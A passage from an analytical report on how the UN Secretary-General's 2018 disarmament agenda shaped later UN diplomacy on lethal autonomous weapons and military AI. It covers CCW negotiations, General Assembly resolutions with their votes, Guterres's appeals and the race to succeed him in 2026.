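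Treaty supporters want common limits rather than letting each state choose how much human control is enough. Otherwise, a government could decide that a single order at launch is enough for a weapon that searches for targets for a day, and no other state could say that it had broken a rule. The seven sponsoring states argued that the remaining disagreements should be handled in a negotiation, not another round of discussion. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Part of its case does not depend on how well the weapons work. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

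The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different questions, because evidence that a weapon is accurate cannot refute a moral objection to it. They seem more likely to agree on the ban on unpredictable weapons, because it requires no such moral premise and commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons whose effects they cannot foresee.

### The dispute over consensus

Critics blame the CCW's consensus procedure as much as any government. Løvold links it to the lack of any new protocol since the 2003 one on explosive remnants of war. The November conference fits this criticism, because only five states had voted against a call for negotiations in the First Committee three weeks earlier, yet two of them, Russia and the United States, largely got the mandate they preferred. France and the United Kingdom, which had opposed new law in 2018, were not among the five.

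The usual reply is that the main military powers take part in the CCW. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed all the states concerned to take part, including those with advanced technology, and that consensus was essential to this. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrain Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons untouched. The convention has also worked before. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

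The strength of this reply depends on how likely the reluctant powers are to accept a rule eventually. If they stay in the talks mainly to keep the text weak, their presence adds little. Blinding lasers were also an easier case, because few armed forces expected to depend on them, whereas many now expect to depend on autonomy. Still, a modest text that Russia and the United States followed might protect more civilians than a strict treaty that neither joined. Nobody can tell before 2028 whether the GGE will produce even a modest text.

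ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but also a matter of a "glass half full or half empty". The mandate gives some support to the hopeful reading because it names a binding protocol as one possible result. The GGE's next session starts on 1 March 2027.

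### The agenda's part in the talks

Little in these events can be traced to the agenda. UNODA serves as the convention's secretariat and would have supported the GGE's sessions without the agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* shows that Guterres sent a message to the 2021 conference. When explaining the 2023 mandate, In den Bosch cited calls for a quick result from Guterres and the president of the ICRC, but the Guterres call was a later appeal and not the 2018 agenda.

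Guterres had asked for human control "at all times", but the December 2025 rolling text applies those words to human responsibility and requires only that control suit the context. People were also discussing human judgement and control before the agenda. The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" by 2013.

Without the agenda, the parties would very probably have held the same talks and had the same dispute over the word "negotiate". The GGE already existed, the parties wrote its mandates, and the governments that resisted a treaty in 2026 had resisted one before Guterres published the agenda. The agenda did put the Secretary-General on record early in favour of new rules, so his later appeals had a precedent and a chair facing a deadline could quote him.

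## How far the agenda influenced later UN work on military AI

The agenda had little chance of changing the outcome in Geneva, but Guterres had more freedom in his own speeches and reports, and supporters of new rules had a large majority in the General Assembly. A later document probably owes something to the agenda if it cites the agenda, repeats its distinctive wording or carries out one of its actions. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because campaigners and some governments were asking for human control before 2018. Even a document that cites the agenda might have been the same without it.

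### How Guterres's position hardened

In May 2018 Guterres offered to support "political or legally binding" measures, and by November he was calling for a ban. In July 2023, in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, he recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots' *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law* reports. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all others.

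The proposed treaty was firmer than the 2018 agenda about legal form but less strict about human control. A weapon that someone only oversees would not be prohibited, although Guterres had asked in 2018 for control at all times. Because the prohibition's two conditions are joined by "and", the treaty, read literally, would also permit a weapon that operates without any human control, subject to regulation, as long as armed forces could use it lawfully.

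In October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, issued a joint appeal on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For other autonomous weapons, they asked for limits on where, when and for how long armed forces use them, on the types of targets and on the scale of force. They also wanted a person to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. The agenda had none of this detail. These limits probably came from the ICRC instead, which had recommended much the same ones in 2021.

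The appeal does share one of the agenda's arguments, that weapons which seem to reduce the risks of war may make leaders more willing to start one. The agenda's wording also survived, mainly because Guterres kept using it. In 2018 he wrote of moral objections to giving machines "the discretion and power to end human life", and the appeal calls for a ban on machines with "the power and discretion to take lives" without human involvement. He used almost the same words in a message to a UN meeting in May 2025, which UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* quotes.

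By 2026 Guterres seems to have been borrowing from the Geneva talks. The rolling text joined "judgement" to "control", and he did the same that July at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum open to every member state. The forum deals with civilian AI, but he pointed out that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he describes "killer robots" as machines that select a target and take a life "without human control and judgment", and says international law must ban them.

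In the same speech Guterres gave a short history of the UN's work on AI, from his first General Assembly address in 2017, through his advisory body on AI in 2023, to two agreements that states adopted in 2024, the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact. He left out the 2018 agenda, and so does the timeline in Johnson's UN News article about the event, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Both histories are about AI in general, so a disarmament document was easy to omit, but the omission suggests that Guterres no longer regarded the agenda as an important step.

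His requests on timing became more modest as the deadline approached. In 2023 he wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. On 25 August 2026 he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, and in the text the ICRC published they asked for negotiations to "begin now". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November he urged the CCW review conference to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. The conference did not agree to do so.

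Guterres never proposed a treaty banning every autonomous weapon, although the language of some speeches suggested one. Fortune (2026) notes that the August appeal did not call for a blanket ban but again asked for a mix of prohibitions and restrictions.

The 2026 deadline is the best evidence that Guterres influenced governments. Four months after the 2023 policy brief, the CCW parties also chose 2026 as the deadline for the GGE, and In den Bosch later cited Guterres's appeal. But 2026 was a natural choice because a review conference was already due that year. The 2018 agenda set no deadline, so any influence on the date came from the 2023 brief and the joint appeal.

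### The move to the General Assembly

In the autumn of 2023, after the GGE had met for six years without agreeing on rules, Austria led a group of states that took the issue to the General Assembly. The more than 60 UN members outside the CCW could take part there, and supporters of new rules could show how many they were.

The first resolution, 78/241, asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views on LAWS, including on the role of people in the use of force. He published them in 2024 in report A/79/88, whose conclusions repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The second resolution, 79/62, provided for consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025.

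The UN overstates these meetings when it calls them "open informal negotiations" in its 2025 report on science and technology. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, told UN News that "we are not yet negotiating" and called that a problem. She did see agreement forming on prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. Participants still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how a law could require "meaningful human control".

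A third resolution in 2025 asked the CCW parties to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations. The fourth, which the First Committee approved on 29 October 2026, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reports. The committee voted as follows:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
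| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support was about as broad in 2026 as in 2023, although the request was now for negotiations rather than a report. The important change was that the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, opposed the next two. By then it had a new administration, and the resolutions had begun to point towards negotiations. Prospects in the CCW could therefore weaken despite the large majority, because the United States can block decisions there.

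The agenda deserves at most a little credit for the General Assembly's work. Guterres had promised to support states in developing new measures, and his staff did so when they gathered views and prepared the report. But they were also carrying out the Assembly's instructions. The UN's 2026 budget plan lists resolution 79/62 among the disarmament programme's mandates. UN officials would have had to do what the resolution required even without the agenda.

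The Assembly also declined to start negotiations by majority vote, an option the agenda had suggested, and left them to the CCW in all four resolutions. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW remains blocked. One model is the Oslo Process, in which Norway and other governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside the UN. Rauf thought a similar process for autonomous weapons would depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028.

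### Military AI beyond weapons

Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and recommend targets. If a program lists buildings that an enemy may be using and an officer approves each strike, the program falls outside the agenda's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person intervenes before the attack. But the officer may have little time to check the recommendation, or may trust the program too much.

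The agenda covers such uses in one sentence, which calls for wider study of AI in "other military systems". It does not explicitly extend its demand for human control to those uses. However, that demand concerns the use of force in general, so it could be read to cover cases where an officer approves strikes without checking them.

In the 2023 policy brief, Guterres went further and asked states to develop norms, rules and principles for the design, development and use of military AI, according to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General's Policy Brief*. They would do this through a multilateral process that included companies, researchers and civil society. This recommendation was separate from the one for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and it did not call for binding rules.

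States accepted only part of this in the Pact for the Future, a political commitment rather than a treaty, which they adopted in September 2024. On autonomous weapons, they agreed to advance the Geneva discussions "with urgency" towards an instrument. They did not decide whether it should be binding, and they did not endorse Guterres's deadline. On other military AI, they agreed to keep assessing its risks and possible benefits.

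Three months later the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage from design to retirement. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and risks for international peace and security, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons. The resulting report, A/80/78, appeared in 2025. A follow-up resolution that year provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 but gave governments no mandate to write rules.

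These steps resemble what the agenda had asked for, since they consist mostly of study and discussion, but there is little other evidence that the agenda influenced them. A call for further study is too general to have distinctive wording that others could repeat, and the sponsors' own earlier work explains the resolution better.

Separating autonomous weapons from other military AI has made both subjects easier to discuss, but it may leave a gap between them. Governments could agree on strict rules for a drone that chooses its own target but have none for software that chooses a target and asks an officer to confirm it. Guterres addressed this at a Security Council debate in September 2025, where he called for strict human oversight of all military uses of AI and said that machines must never make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General warns humanity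 cannot rely on algorithms*. His call covers far more systems than the 2018 agenda's passage on autonomous weapons, but he again used "oversight", which is a weaker word than "control".

### Other explanations

The campaign for a treaty predates the agenda and explains much of what happened after 2018. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 270 organisations, told Guterres's staff before the 2023 policy brief that a legally binding instrument was urgently needed. Thirty-three governments also sent written comments, and by the coalition's account eleven of them, including Austria, China, France and Russia, raised autonomous weapons or military uses of new technology. That account presents the brief as building on *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 report, and does not mention the 2018 agenda. The coalition has an interest in showing that its submission mattered, but the brief did recommend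 the treaty it had asked for.

Sponsor states did work that campaigners and a Secretary-General could not. Austria promoted the LAWS resolutions and hosted an international conference on these weapons in Vienna in April 2024. The Netherlands chaired the GGE while it produced the rolling text. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, presents the September 2026 agreement as the result of talks that the Netherlands led.

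The Netherlands and South Korea had also started a series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023 and Seoul in September 2024. Only weeks after the Seoul summit, the same two governments brought resolution 79/239 to the First Committee. The summits are therefore a much more convincing origin for the resolution than one sentence in the 2018 agenda.

Wartime use made the subject more urgent. In the September 2025 speech, Guterres called recent conflicts "testing grounds for AI-powered targeting and autonomy" (quoted in Robotics and Automation News, 2025). UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* links the August 2026 appeal to reports, which it describes as unconfirmed, that armed forces were using fully autonomous drones in battle. Most of the evidence about AI in war concerns other systems. Common Dreams, an advocacy-minded news site, cites a *Washington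 Post* report that Palantir's Maven software helped US commanders select 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so the average does not tell us how long anyone spent on a target, but at that pace approval by a person may not amount to much control.

However, war cannot explain why the UN's work took the direction it did, because it mainly made the issue more important to both sides. It gave campaigners and the ICRC a reason to demand limits sooner, but also gave armed forces a reason to keep their options open. Russia has opposed the General Assembly's resolutions throughout its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the United States continued to oppose them after the war on Iran.

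### Evidence of continuity

The best evidence for the agenda's influence comes from inside the UN. UNODA and UNIDIR have both described work promised in the agenda as part of its implementation, and UNODA still says in its plan for 2026 that the agenda will inform its work.

In May 2025 the Committee for Programme and Coordination, a group of states that reviews the UN Secretariat's planned work, discussed the 2026 plan. One delegation objected to the plan's reference to the agenda because the agenda was the Secretary-General's initiative, member states had not developed it, and some of them did not support parts of it. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2025) does not name the delegation. The committee took no position on the objection and recommended that the General Assembly consider the plan.

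The objection is better evidence of the agenda's weak standing than of its continued importance. Seven years on, a government could still challenge UN officials merely for saying that the agenda informed their work. Delegations in this committee examine wording closely, and making one complaint takes little effort. A delegation also objected to references to the Pact for the Future, which member states had negotiated and adopted themselves.

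The agenda therefore influenced the UN Secretariat, where it helped to organise research, and Guterres's own language, since it gave him phrases that he used for years. There is little sign that it changed what governments did. Austria, the Netherlands and South Korea had their own reasons to act, and the campaign was already asking for a treaty. Even without the agenda, Guterres would probably still have called for a ban, since he had raised the effects of AI on global security in his first address to the General Assembly in 2017.

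António Guterres's personal influence was greater than the agenda's. By repeating his demand for controls on autonomous weapons for eight years, the Secretary-General made it harder for governments to treat the subject as marginal, and his 2026 deadline gave supporters a date to hold others to. Nobody can say how much the agenda contributed to this, because Guterres remained in office and kept restating his position in newer texts.

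### The next Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 4 December the Security Council had not chosen a successor for the General Assembly to appoint, so there is no successor's position on autonomous weapons to report. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the council's tenth straw poll. Eleven of the 15 members encouraged her candidacy, but two permanent members discouraged it. Eight members encouraged Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, and one permanent member opposed her. Some diplomats expected that an under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker.

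Two of the other candidates spoke about AI only in general terms when they appeared before the General Assembly in August. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness AI's opportunities and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity in the age of AI. Neither promise commits the candidate to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

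The next Secretary-General will have to carry out the tasks that the General Assembly assigns on autonomous weapons and military AI, but will be free to stop calling for a ban.
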